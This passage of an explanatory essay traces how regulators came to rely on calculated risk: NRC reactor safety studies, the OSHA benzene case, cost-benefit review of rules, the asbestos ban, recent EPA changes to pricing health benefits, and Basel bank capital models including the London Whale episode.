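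On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary. In the statement Hendrie sent to Congress, the commissioners added that they no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. They still wanted their staff to use the method more widely. Staff could use it to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision.

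### Three Mile Island and the safety goals

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radioactivity got out.

Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to the risk, while regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Lewis and colleagues had complained in September 1978 that neither the NRC's research nor its rules adequately reflected this finding. The accident therefore made the study look right about where the danger lay. It gave less support to the estimate of a 1 in 20,000 chance of a melt per reactor-year. That estimate implied only a 1.5% chance of a melt within 300 reactor-years, or about 7% at the pessimistic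 end of the team's range, although a single accident could still have been bad luck.

Official inquiries into Three Mile Island recommended wider use of probabilistic methods, and the NRC began to work out how safe a reactor had to be. In 1986, after a trial period, it adopted safety goals with two numerical limits. For people living close to a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. For people in the wider area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

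Rasmussen's team had put the average American's chance of dying in an accident at 1 in 1,600 a year, so the first limit allows a nuclear risk of about 1 in 1.6 million. Their estimate for people living in the general vicinity of a reactor was 1 in 5 billion, about 3,000 times lower. The commissioners took public comments but chose the 0.1% themselves, making a decision that Rasmussen's team had left to society at large. They presented the goals as a guide for their rules in general, not as a test each plant had to pass.

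In a 1995 policy statement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told its staff to increase the use of probabilistic risk assessment in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. Older engineering principles, such as having several independent barriers, stayed in force. One declared purpose was to remove unnecessary conservatism from the rules, which gave plant owners a way to argue for looser requirements. The NRC now describes its approach as "risk-informed", meaning that it combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgment.

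The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried to avoid repeating the mistakes of the 1975 study. In June 1989, it set up a special committee to check the methods and conclusions of a successor study of five plants. In that study, the NRC advised caution about any estimate that put the probability of core damage below 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year.

### Better engineering or false assurance

Wellock argues that the method's great achievement was to show engineers what they did not know. The AEC's leaders had wanted a public relations tool that would confirm their one-in-a-million estimate. The 1974 draft instead estimated the probability of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 and traced most of the risk to seemingly minor events. As an example of the method's benefit, Lewis and colleagues cite a check valve problem that was the largest contributor to the melt probability of one reactor type. By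 1978, the plants with the problem had dealt with it.

Engineers can learn what to fix first from a fault tree even if its probabilities are wrong. In the example with two pumps, suppose the pumps and the power supply all fail twice as often as the analyst thinks. The system then fails about twice as often too, but the shared power supply is still the largest cause of failure and the first thing to fix. The ranking is wrong only if the analyst has badly misjudged one item relative to the others or nearly left it out, as happened with fire in 1975.

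In *Empires built on sand* (2020), the sociologist John Downer and the physicist M. V. Ramana object to using calculated failure rates as proof that a plant is safe. They argue that engineers normally earn their authority through experience, because people can see that bridges stay up. Reactors will never run long enough to confirm a failure rate of one in a million years, so the figure depends on every model and assumption behind it. Suppose an analyst calculates that rate, but there is a 10% chance that the model omits something and the true rate is one in 1,000 years. The overall probability of a failure in any given year is then about 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of it comes from doubt about the model, which cannot be measured from records of component failures.

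They add that the same ignorance affects the reactor itself. If engineers misunderstand how a part will age, they will miscalculate its failure rate and design it badly. A later report by the Union of Concerned Scientists lists such assumptions in American risk studies, including that ageing causes no damage and that reactor vessels cannot fail. Embrittlement, however, had forced one plant to close.

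Downer and Ramana's main case is the AP1000, a reactor design that the NRC certified in 2005. Its manufacturer, Westinghouse, calculated a frequency of one core melt in 2.4 million reactor-years, more than 20 times lower than the level at which the NRC's own study had advised caution.

They also say that catastrophic accidents have happened orders of magnitude more often than predicted in official assessments. This is truer of some assessments than of others. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years, with core melts in three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 implies 0.7 accidents in that time, so it was too low by a factor of about four, while the AEC's earlier estimate of one in a million was too low by a factor of about 200. The comparison is rough, since Chernobyl had a very different design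 and three reactors melted down at Fukushima.

Downer and Ramana argue that misplaced faith in these figures also narrows what the public can dispute. Governments plan evacuations for small releases but not for the largest ones, and economists leave catastrophes out of the cost of nuclear power. Vermont's government wanted to close the ageing Vermont Yankee plant on safety grounds, but the NRC had just renewed the plant's licence for 20 years. The owner sued the state in 2011, a month after Fukushima. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that the state could not overrule the NRC, which was the sole authority on reactor safety. The owner later closed the plant for economic reasons.

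The Vermont case is better evidence of the NRC's legal authority than of the influence of numbers, because the state would have lost even if the NRC had relied on engineers' opinions alone. Before 1975, outsiders had even less to work with. The AEC called the probability of the worst accident "exceedingly low" based on a poll of experts. Lewis's group could find the square root in the control-rod calculation because Rasmussen's team had written it down. But the review took seven specialists a year, with the NRC's full cooperation, and few people living near a reactor could have done the same.

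## The benzene ruling and White House review of regulations

The Atomic Energy Commission chose to calculate the risk of a reactor accident. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the Labor Department that sets safety rules for employers, had to assess a risk before it could regulate. In February 1981 President Reagan went further and ordered most federal agencies to show that the benefits of a new rule outweighed its costs.

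### Cutting the benzene limit from 10 to 1

Benzene is a liquid that evaporates quickly. Refineries, chemical plants and rubber factories use it, and breathing large amounts can cause leukaemia. From 1971 OSHA let employers expose workers to an average of 10 parts of benzene per million parts of air (ppm). In 1978 it cut the limit to 1 ppm.

OSHA had not established that benzene was dangerous at 10 ppm. Its general policy for carcinogens was to assume that no level was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, which put the burden of proof on employers. It then set the limit at the lowest level that would not ruin the industry. While preparing the rule, OSHA asked the public whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit but did not ask whether 10 ppm was harmful.

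OSHA estimated that the new limit would require $266 million in equipment, plus operating costs of about $200 million in the first year and $34 million in each later year. It would lower the exposure of about 35,000 workers. Start-up costs came to $1,390 per worker in rubber factories and $82,000 in the refineries that made benzene. An industry witness calculated that the rule would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. On that figure, 30 years of the rule would cost more than $1.4 billion and save ten lives, or about $145 million for each. OSHA rejected the witness's estimate because it did not fit the deaths already on record, but offered none of its own, saying the data did not allow one.

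The data were thin. Dow Chemical had studied 594 workers and found three leukaemia deaths, when 0.2 would be expected in a group that size. None of the three had breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm of benzene. Chance alone would produce three or more deaths in only about 1 in 870 such groups. But the three men had probably worked with other carcinogens too, and Dow found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much heavier exposure.

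A study that found no deaths would have been just as inconclusive. If benzene doubled the risk, raising expected leukaemia deaths from 0.2 to 0.4, a group of this size would still have none about two times in three. When evidence is this weak, the side with the burden of proof usually loses.

### What counts as a significant risk

In July 1980 the Supreme Court struck the rule down by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the lead opinion, and three colleagues joined most of it. He reasoned that Congress had asked for workplaces to be safe but not free of all risk. He noted that people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to show that an existing limit more likely than not left workers with a "significant risk" before tightening it.

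Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not a significant risk. If regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant. He left OSHA to decide where, within this millionfold range, a risk becomes significant. He wrote that the test was not "a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability, and it could make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them.

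Stevens's main worry was how much power OSHA would otherwise have. Thousands of workplace chemicals are known or suspected carcinogens. Under OSHA's policy, evidence that one of them caused cancer at very high doses would be enough to require cutting every exposure to the lowest feasible level. Stevens also pointed out that OSHA was inconsistent, because it already ignored some risks as too small to matter. It did not require medical checks where benzene was below 0.5 ppm, largely because the small benefit did not justify the cost.

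In a separate opinion, Justice Powell would also have required OSHA to show that a rule's costs bore a reasonable relation to its benefits, according to ELR's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*.

Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, replied that nobody could know the size of the risk. Leukaemia can take more than 20 years to develop, and employers had only recently brought exposures down towards 10 ppm. Direct evidence about exposures between 1 and 10 ppm would not exist for a long time. If OSHA had to wait for it, workers rather than employers would bear the consequences of gaps in medical knowledge. Marshall also foresaw that OSHA might satisfy the judges by choosing arbitrary assumptions, calculating a risk from them and misleading the public about how much it knew. He argued that facts could at best describe a risk, and that whether to tolerate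 it was a question of policy.

In 1987, nine years after its first attempt, OSHA again set the benzene limit at 1 ppm. This time it included a calculation, which estimated that exposure to 10 ppm over a working life carried a risk well above one in a thousand. The studies had improved, but OSHA still had to extrapolate from the heavier exposures of earlier decades. So the ruling did not leave OSHA powerless, which Marshall had feared it might.

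### The test in later rules

OSHA came to treat a one-in-a-thousand risk over a working life as clearly significant, adopting as its threshold a figure that Stevens had offered in passing as an example. In 1981, in the case behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Court upholds OSHA cotton dust exposure standards*, textile companies argued that OSHA also had to show that a rule was worth its cost. The justices ruled that it did not, because Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it told OSHA to protect workers as far as feasible.

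The significance test still blocked some exposure limits. A Justice Department brief gives the example of dust in cottonseed oil mills. All the medical experts agreed that the dust was biologically active, and they recommended medical monitoring of the workers, partly to collect the missing evidence about the risk. But OSHA applied the benzene test and found too little evidence that lower exposure limits would substantially reduce a significant risk.

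In 1989 OSHA tried to update its limits for 428 substances in a single rule. A federal appeals court threw out the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance. Many of the limits OSHA adopted in 1971, based on 1960s science, are still in force.

Requiring an agency to justify its rules with numbers gives an advantage to firms that can pay to attack those numbers, and the ruling added to it. OSHA has to defend every step of its calculation for each chemical, and one weak step may be enough for a court to send the rule back, while the firms do not have to prove that the chemical is safe. A union can also sue on the ground that a limit is too lax, but its members work under the old limit while the case goes on.

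### White House review

Reagan's Executive Order 12291 extended cost-benefit analysis, which the Army engineers had long used for dams, to regulation across the government. As far as their statutes allowed, it barred agencies from issuing a rule unless the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs. For each major rule, generally one that affected the economy by at least $100 million a year, the agency had to write a regulatory impact analysis and send it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). Congress had created OIRA, a small office within the White House budget office, in 1980 to reduce federal paperwork.

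OIRA could not write rules itself, but it could delay a rule by returning the agency's analysis with questions. It had no laboratories and far fewer specialists than the agencies it supervised. Because the analyses used dollars as a common unit, its staff could compare a rule on truck brakes with one on drinking water and ask why the second cost ten times more per life saved. Agency scientists and lawyers therefore had to persuade a small group of economists and policy analysts who answered to the president.

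The order could not override a statute, and many statutes limit what an agency may consider. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed 15 of its early impact analyses and found that it could use the full results in only six of the decisions. It still thought the analyses were worth doing. They cost $685,000 each on average, about 0.1% of what a major rule costs over five years, and the alternative criteria in statutes, such as "technical feasibility", often left the right decision unclear too.

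President Clinton replaced the order in 1993 but kept the review. His version required benefits to "justify" costs rather than outweigh them. Agencies had to estimate both as fully as they usefully could and consider effects that are hard to quantify. Clinton also set time limits for OIRA and required it to disclose its contacts with outsiders, because critics had complained that companies used the office to weaken rules in private.

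### The value of a statistical life

Deaths avoided make up most of the benefits that agencies claim, so analysts need some way to compare them with dollars. They use the value of a statistical life. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a report by an economics think tank, defines it as follows:

value of a statistical life = what people pay to reduce a risk of death ÷ the reduction in risk

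If people will pay $10 on average to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the value of a statistical life is $1 million. Together, 100,000 such people would pay $1 million to save one of them, without knowing which one. The figure does not measure what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

Many estimates of the value of a life come from wages. If a job pays $500 a year more than a similar safe job and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death, the implied value is $5 million. Reason's *The Price of Life* (1994) reports a similar figure from a 1989 article on dangerous work. The method assumes that workers know the risk and could take another job, but rubber workers who breathed benzene in the 1940s did not know that it might give them leukaemia.

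With such a value, an analyst can rank rules by their cost per life saved. *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, a table in 1984 dollars, lists the 1967 rule on safer steering columns at $100,000 per life saved and 1,300 lives saved a year. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis often cite such tables to argue that government could save more lives by moving money from expensive rules to cheap ones.

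The law professor Lisa Heinzerling examined the best-known table of this kind in 1998. Some of the expensive rules on it had never taken effect, and its compiler had discounted future lives in the same way as future money. At 10% a year, the standard federal rate at the time, a life saved in 30 years counts as about one-seventeenth of a life saved today. A rule that prevents cancer deaths 30 years from now therefore looks about 17 times as expensive per life as one that prevents car-crash deaths today, even if both rules cost the same and save the same number of people.

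### The asbestos ban

In 1979 the EPA began work on a ban on asbestos, a fire-resistant, fibrous mineral that causes lung disease and cancer. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies. In 1989 the EPA banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. The text of the ban includes a section on compliance with Reagan's order.

The EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 after discounting, for $450 million to $800 million. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million a life, no more than the wage studies suggested people would pay. Manufacturers sued under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the law behind the ban. A federal appeals court in New Orleans looked at the products separately, and Judge Jerry Smith (1991) used the EPA's figures in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

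| Banned product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

The average was much lower because brakes and similar parts, which were cheap to replace, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives saved. Smith declined to name a proper price for a life, but he wrote that the EPA's willingness to defend spending $23.7 million to save less than a third of a life showed that its economic review was "meaningless".

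Smith also ruled that the EPA had left far too much uncounted by counting lives saved over only 13 years, up to 2000, and calling any later ones "unquantified benefits". Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, so the later lives could have been most of the total. If the pipe ban had saved 30 lives in the long run instead of three, each would have cost about $4 million to $8 million. Smith said the EPA could let unquantified benefits tip a close case but could not use them as a "trump card". He also told the agency to discount lives based on when the illness appears rather than when the exposure happens. At a rate of 3%, a cancer that appears after 30 years would then count for 0.41 of a life.

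The EPA had not calculated the risks of substitutes either. Non-asbestos brakes might cause more road deaths in older cars designed for asbestos brakes. Plastic pipe contains vinyl chloride. In a separate proceeding, the EPA had estimated that plants making the plastic might cause up to 20 cancer deaths a year, while the ban on asbestos pipe would prevent fewer than one a year.

The law also required the "least burdensome" adequate measure. The EPA had compared a complete ban only with adding no further regulation. Smith wanted the agency to first assess the costs and benefits of each milder option, starting with measures such as labels. This requirement multiplied the number of calculations an agency had to defend. He sent the ban back to the EPA.

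According to Rothschild (2024), the EPA never again tried to use its powers under that law to ban a chemical already on the market. Some EPA staff and environmental groups blamed the duty to weigh costs and benefits. Smith's opinion supports them only in part. He would have been "tempted" to uphold the ban on brakes, by far the most valuable part of the rule, if the manufacturers had disputed only the deaths and costs. But he also faulted the EPA for leaving out road safety and the milder options. In 2016 Congress removed the words "least burdensome" from the law and told the EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. In 2024 the EPA banned the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported.

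The ruling also suggests that the EPA and the judges had different ideas of a reasonable price. Resources for the Future's *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save* found that the EPA had in practice balanced costs against lives. Other things being equal, it was less likely to choose a standard that cost more and more likely to choose one that saved more people. But Reason reports an estimate of $49 million per life for the asbestos ban. This figure is far above the average because economists derived it from what the EPA was willing to spend to save one additional life.

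### Older people's lives

In 2003 a dispute broke out over whether every life should have the same value. The EPA's analysis of President George W. Bush's Clear Skies plan to cut power plant pollution included, alongside its usual estimate, an alternative that valued the life of a person under 70 at $3.7 million and that of an older person at $2.3 million. The lower figure came from a British survey about road safety, in which older people were willing to pay less to reduce their risk.

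The adjustment mattered because air pollution kills mostly older people. If 75 of 100 people saved are over 70, the benefit falls from $370 million to $265 million. A rule that costs $300 million would pass under the usual estimate but fail under the alternative.

Opponents called the adjustment the "senior death discount", and older people protested at EPA hearings. In May 2003 Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the EPA, said the agency would not use it. John Graham, the head of OIRA, also told agencies to drop it, though he still favoured counting years of life as well as lives. Sunstein defended that approach at the time, arguing that a programme saving young people saves more years. Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore, law professors who also defended cost-benefit analysis, rejected the idea that an older person's life is worth less. No calculation could settle this disagreement, and agencies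 dropped the adjustment because of public anger before a court or economists could make them do so.

### For and against the numbers

Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, argues that an agency that cannot estimate a rule's benefits can still calculate how large they would need to be to justify its cost. He gives the example of a Justice Department rule against rape in prisons. The rule cost about $470 million a year. Nobody knew how many assaults it would prevent, and many people would find it offensive to put a price on one. But the department estimated that about 200,000 inmates a year suffered sexual abuse, and the rule would be worthwhile if it protected even a small fraction of them. The same method could have helped OSHA in 1978. If each life is valued at $5 million, the benzene rule had to save about 290 workers in 30 years to justify its cost, and OSHA could have said whether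 it thought that plausible.

Revesz and Livermore, in *Retaking Rationality* (2008), blamed environmental groups for boycotting cost-benefit analysis, which left industry to shape it. Analysts had learned to count a rule's unintended harms, as Smith demanded for asbestos substitutes, but often left out its unintended benefits. Their later book, *Reviving Rationality* (2020), covers the clearest example of this omission. In 2011 the EPA estimated that a rule on mercury from power plants would cost $9.6 billion a year and bring benefits of $37 billion to $90 billion. Only $4 million to $6 million of the benefits came from reducing mercury. The rest came from reducing soot, which the same filters would catch. Under President Trump, the EPA later argued that the soot benefits should not count, which turned the rule's large estimated gain into a large loss, although its effects on the air had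 not changed.

Ackerman and Heinzerling, who object to pricing life at all, also argue that cost-benefit analysis would have blocked some of the best decisions of the past. With Rachel Massey, they re-examined leaded petrol, a favourite example of Sunstein's. The EPA ordered the first reductions in lead in the early 1970s, when nobody could have estimated the benefits properly. Blood tests in the late 1970s then showed that the lead in people's blood was falling in step with the lead in petrol. The EPA's 1985 cost-benefit study, which strongly supported removing the lead, depended on this evidence, which existed because the EPA had acted before it could estimate the benefits.

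The law professor Wendy Wagner made a different criticism in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995). She argued that courts and political opponents push agencies to present policy choices as science, because judges defer more readily to scientific findings than to value judgments. Her main example is the use of high-dose results to estimate the risk from low doses. The physicist Alvin Weinberg had calculated in 1972 that it would take 8 billion mice to confirm a 0.5% rise in mutations from a low dose of radiation. Nobody can do that experiment, so agencies have to choose which curve to use for the estimate.

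Suppose that workers who breathe 100 ppm of a chemical have an extra cancer risk of 1 in 10. If risk rises in proportion to dose, the risk at 10 ppm is 1 in 100. If it rises with the square of the dose, the risk is 1 in 1,000. If the chemical is harmless below 20 ppm, the risk is zero. All three curves fit the observation, and the choice among them determines whether the risk is "significant". An agency may have a good reason for its choice, such as preferring to err on the side of protection. Wagner complains that the agency will usually describe the choice as technical, leaving the public unable to see or dispute it, a problem Marshall predicted in 1980.

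### Air pollution without a dollar value

On 12 January 2026, according to Harvard EELP's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), the EPA said it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and PM2.5, the particles in soot and smog small enough to get deep into the lungs. The statement appeared in the economic analysis of a rule on pollution from gas turbines. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reports that an internal email extended the change to every proposal from the EPA's air office.

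The EPA argued that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", particularly now that the air is cleaner and the effects of further reductions are harder to measure. According to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), a spokesperson said the EPA still considers effects on health, and the agency promised to resume producing such figures when its models are rigorous enough.

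This argument has some merit. Economists at the think tank Resources for the Future accept that the estimates become less certain where the air is already fairly clean. But they point out that the EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, that its scientific advisers had repeatedly approved the methods, and that nearly all the experts it consulted saw no level below which PM2.5 is harmless. If single figures are misleading, the obvious remedy is to publish the ranges.

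The EPA has also kept its dollar figures for costs, though these are uncertain too. For smaller turbines, the EPA (2026) lacked data on the controls that its rule would require, so it used the price of a different system, selective catalytic reduction. It acknowledged that this probably made the costs too high. In 1991 Smith stopped the EPA from using uncounted benefits to justify a strict rule. The EPA now leaves benefits uncounted while it weakens rules, so it reports the savings in dollars but the pollution in tons.

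When the EPA proposed a stricter version of the turbine rule in 2024, it valued the health benefits at $107 million to $505 million. The final rule gives no such estimate. The proposal would have cut nitrogen oxides by 2,659 tons in 2032, compared with 15 to 296 tons under the final rule, which may increase pollution in the years before. These figures come from a petition that the Sierra Club, the Environmental Defense Fund and two other groups (2026) sent to the EPA in March. They object that the EPA gave no notice of its new method and no chance to comment on it. Asbestos manufacturers won on a similar point in 1991, because the EPA had revealed one of its methods only after the hearings. Opponents of deregulation can therefore also invoke an agency's duty to justify its decisions, although here they have to argue that the EPA should have made an estimate, rather than attack one it made.

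In February 2026 the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles, and in September it repealed most of those for power plants. Health and environmental groups sued over the power plant repeal within days (Gopal 2026, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA’s Latest Attempt*). They accuse the EPA of discounting the harm from higher emissions, among other things. The court had not ruled by 5 October (Jones 2026, *EPA Power Repeal Faces Health Group Lawsuit*).

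Outsiders have done the calculation themselves. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November, estimates that the completed and planned repeals will cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. For power plants, it puts the lost health benefits at more than double the savings that the EPA claims. The economists could do this because they had their own models of the car market and the electricity grid. Few other critics have such models, and the EPA has no duty to adopt the result. Joe Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, said in Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* that the official figures had helped the public understand what a rule was worth.

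The national limit on PM2.5 has proved harder to undo. In 2024 the EPA lowered it from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre and said the change would bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032. Its legal case did not depend on that figure, because the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to protect health with an adequate margin of safety, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the agency may not consider costs when setting such limits. In June 2026 a federal appeals court rejected challenges from Republican states and business groups and refused the Trump administration's request to cancel the limit, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*. A month later another court gave the EPA until 6 February 2027 to decide which areas meet the limit, according to *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* (Jones, 2026).

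## Banks that calculate their own risk under the Basel rules

OSHA and the EPA had to calculate a rule's effects before they could impose it on companies. In bank supervision, which some writers want governments to copy for AI labs, the companies do much of the calculating. Since the late 1990s, large banks have measured their own risk, and supervisors have used the results to set how much capital each bank must hold.

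A bank's capital is money that it raised from shareholders or kept from past profits and does not have to pay back. A bank with $100 billion of loans and $8 billion of capital can lose $8 billion before it owes more than it owns. Shareholders usually prefer less capital because they earn the same profit on a smaller investment. Losses beyond the capital fall on the bank's lenders, on deposit insurance, or on taxpayers if the government steps in.

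The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, writes common capital standards, which take effect when countries adopt them. Its first accord, in 1988, required capital of at least 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. Under its crude weights, loans to companies counted in full, most home loans at half, and loans to the governments of rich countries at zero. A $100 million loan to a company therefore required $8 million of capital, whether the borrower was thriving or nearly bankrupt.

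### Why supervisors accepted the banks' models

In 1993 the committee proposed a standard formula to cover trading losses as well. Large banks objected that they already had better systems and that the formula gave too little credit for diversification. If two unrelated positions could each lose $100 million on a bad day, together they could lose about √(100² + 100²) = $141 million on an equally rare day, because they seldom both have large losses at once. A formula that adds the two losses requires capital for $200 million. It can even require capital for both a holding and its hedge, which is an asset bought because it gains value when the holding loses value.

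The Basel Committee gave way in its 1996 amendment, which let a bank use its own model for trading risk if its supervisor approved. Banks won this freedom by having better models than their supervisors, whereas Victorian actuaries had kept officials out of their accounts by asking for trust.

The second accord, in 2004, extended the idea to loans. Banks had learned to exploit the crude weights by selling safe loans, which required more capital than they deserved, and keeping risky ones, which paid more interest. Under the new rules a bank could estimate each borrower's probability of default and enter it in a formula that the committee had written. For a loan of two and a half years to a large company, on which the bank would lose 45% in a default, the 2004 formula gives these results:

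| Bank's estimate of the chance of default within a year | Capital for a $100 million loan |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2.4 million |
| 1% | $7.4 million |
| 2% | $9.2 million |
| 5% | $12.0 million |

A bank with honest estimates no longer has a reason to prefer the riskier borrower, but it can still cut the capital it must hold by $1.8 million, about a fifth, if it estimates a borrower's chance of default at 1% when it is really 2%.

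### Value at risk

The 1996 rules measured trading risk using value at risk. A one-day 99% value at risk of $100 million means that the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on only one trading day in 100. Banks often calculate it by taking their current holdings, working out what they would have gained or lost on each of the past 500 trading days, and picking roughly the fifth-worst result. If the past two years were calm, the figure will be low.

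The supervisors wanted enough capital for ten days of losses, since a bank may need that long to sell its positions. If each day's result is independent of the day before, the typical size of a loss grows with the square root of time, so ten days count as √10, or about 3.16 times one day. The supervisors then multiplied by at least three, as a margin for faults in the model:

$100 million × √10 × 3 = $949 million

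If the bank switches to a model that puts the daily figure at $50 million, the requirement drops to $474 million, even though its positions haven't changed. The rule uses an average over 60 trading days, so the full drop takes about three months. The bank can then pay the spare capital out to shareholders or double its positions.

Value at risk also does not measure the size of losses beyond the boundary. Two banks can both report a value at risk of $100 million when one would lose $120 million on its worst days and the other $2 billion. A trader can lower the figure by selling protection against very rare events, which earns steady income and adds losses only beyond the boundary.

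### German loans

Economists have tested whether banks use this freedom in their own favour. *The limits of model-based regulation*, by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, uses records of individual loans in Germany, where banks began to move to the 2004 rules in 2007. The banks moved one loan portfolio at a time, because the supervisor had to approve each model. The economists could therefore compare loans under the new and old rules within the same bank, and loans to the same company from different banks.

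Under the new rules, the banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Under the 2004 formula, a bank that estimates a 1% default rate when the true rate is 1.5% to 2% holds 13% to 20% too little capital for the loan. An earlier paper on the German credit register, *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, found no such error in the banks' estimates for loans that stayed under the traditional rules, where the estimates did not affect capital.

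The financial crisis, which began soon after banks adopted the models, is unlikely to explain the models' errors, because it would have affected estimates for both groups of loans. Behn and colleagues also found that banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk their models understated, so the loan officers seem to have known that these loans were riskier than they reported to the supervisor. In the version published in 2022, they add that banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from it. Large banks, which could afford to build models, benefited at the expense of smaller ones.

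### Trading losses

A bank's trading estimates are easier to check because they can be compared with results every day. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) counted how often banks in the United States, Canada and Europe lost more in a day than their own value-at-risk estimate between 2002 and 2013. If a 99% model is accurate, this should happen about 0.6 times a quarter. It happened far more often after a bank's capital had fallen, which is when a lower capital requirement is most valuable to the bank. In a first draft, they reported that a fall in capital of one standard deviation led to three times as many such days in the next quarter.

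Here too, the explanation could be innocent, because turbulent markets both reduce a bank's capital and produce losses larger than any in its model's recent data. To separate this from deliberate understatement, the economists looked at a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of understating risk changes abruptly, and found that banks' behaviour changed there as well. Understatement was worst when the whole financial system was in trouble. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), a summary of the research, concludes that banks' own risk figures are least informative when accurate figures matter most.

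### The London Whale

The US Senate obtained a record from JPMorgan Chase of what happens inside a bank when somebody changes a model, which neither study shows. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested its spare deposits, and the office's London traders had built up enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. Other traders called one of the London traders the London Whale because of the size of his trades.

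In January 2012 the office exceeded its own value-at-risk limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reports that at the end of the month the bank adopted a new model, which cut the office's figure from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, and the traders kept buying. According to a passage from the report quoted in Common Dreams (2013), analysts had decided that the old model was too conservative, and the bank introduced the new one hurriedly.

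The new model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand. JPMorgan's inquiry later found that one formula divided a change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which alone halved the measured volatility. Even an accidental error like this could benefit the traders, because staff had much less reason to look for faults in a model that put them back under the limit than in one that put them over it.

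The positions went on to lose at least $6.2 billion. Early in 2012, another of the bank's risk measures had shown a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year, and a risk officer had written that the numbers looked like "garbage". In May the bank went back to the old model, which raised its reported value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

JPMorgan had set the limits itself, so the episode is more direct evidence about how a bank treats an inconvenient measurement than about capital requirements. It also reflects badly on the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks. The London office broke its risk rules 330 times in four months, and JPMorgan reported the breaches to the OCC. OCC officials told the Senate they had concentrated on parts of the bank they considered riskier, according to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep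 This Going* (2013).

### Backtesting and approval

Supervisors had expected banks to understate their risk, and the 1996 rules included a check called backtesting. Each bank counts the days in the past 250 on which it lost more than its value at risk. An accurate model should produce two or three such days. The capital multiplier stays at 3 if there are four or fewer, rises to 3.4 if there are five, and reaches its maximum of 4 if there are ten or more.

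The test catches gross errors better than modest ones. Suppose that daily results follow a bell curve and that the true value at risk is $100 million. A bank that reports $88 million should have losses above that figure on about five days a year instead of two or three. In about 44% of years, it will still have four or fewer such days and keep a capital saving of roughly $110 million. A bank that reports $50 million will have about 30 such days a year and get the maximum multiplier. Its requirement will be $50 million × √10 × 4 = $632 million, a third less than the $949 million needed by a bank that reports the true figure. So the multiplier alone does not make large understatement unprofitable, and the more serious threat to the bank is that the supervisor will reject its model.

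*Banks Next Top Model* (2022) describes a bank's decision whether to misreport its risk as a trade-off between holding less capital now and facing penalties later if the supervisor finds out. The amounts at stake grew as American banks' trading portfolios rose from 2.5% of their assets in the early 1990s to 10%, or about $2 trillion, by 2017.

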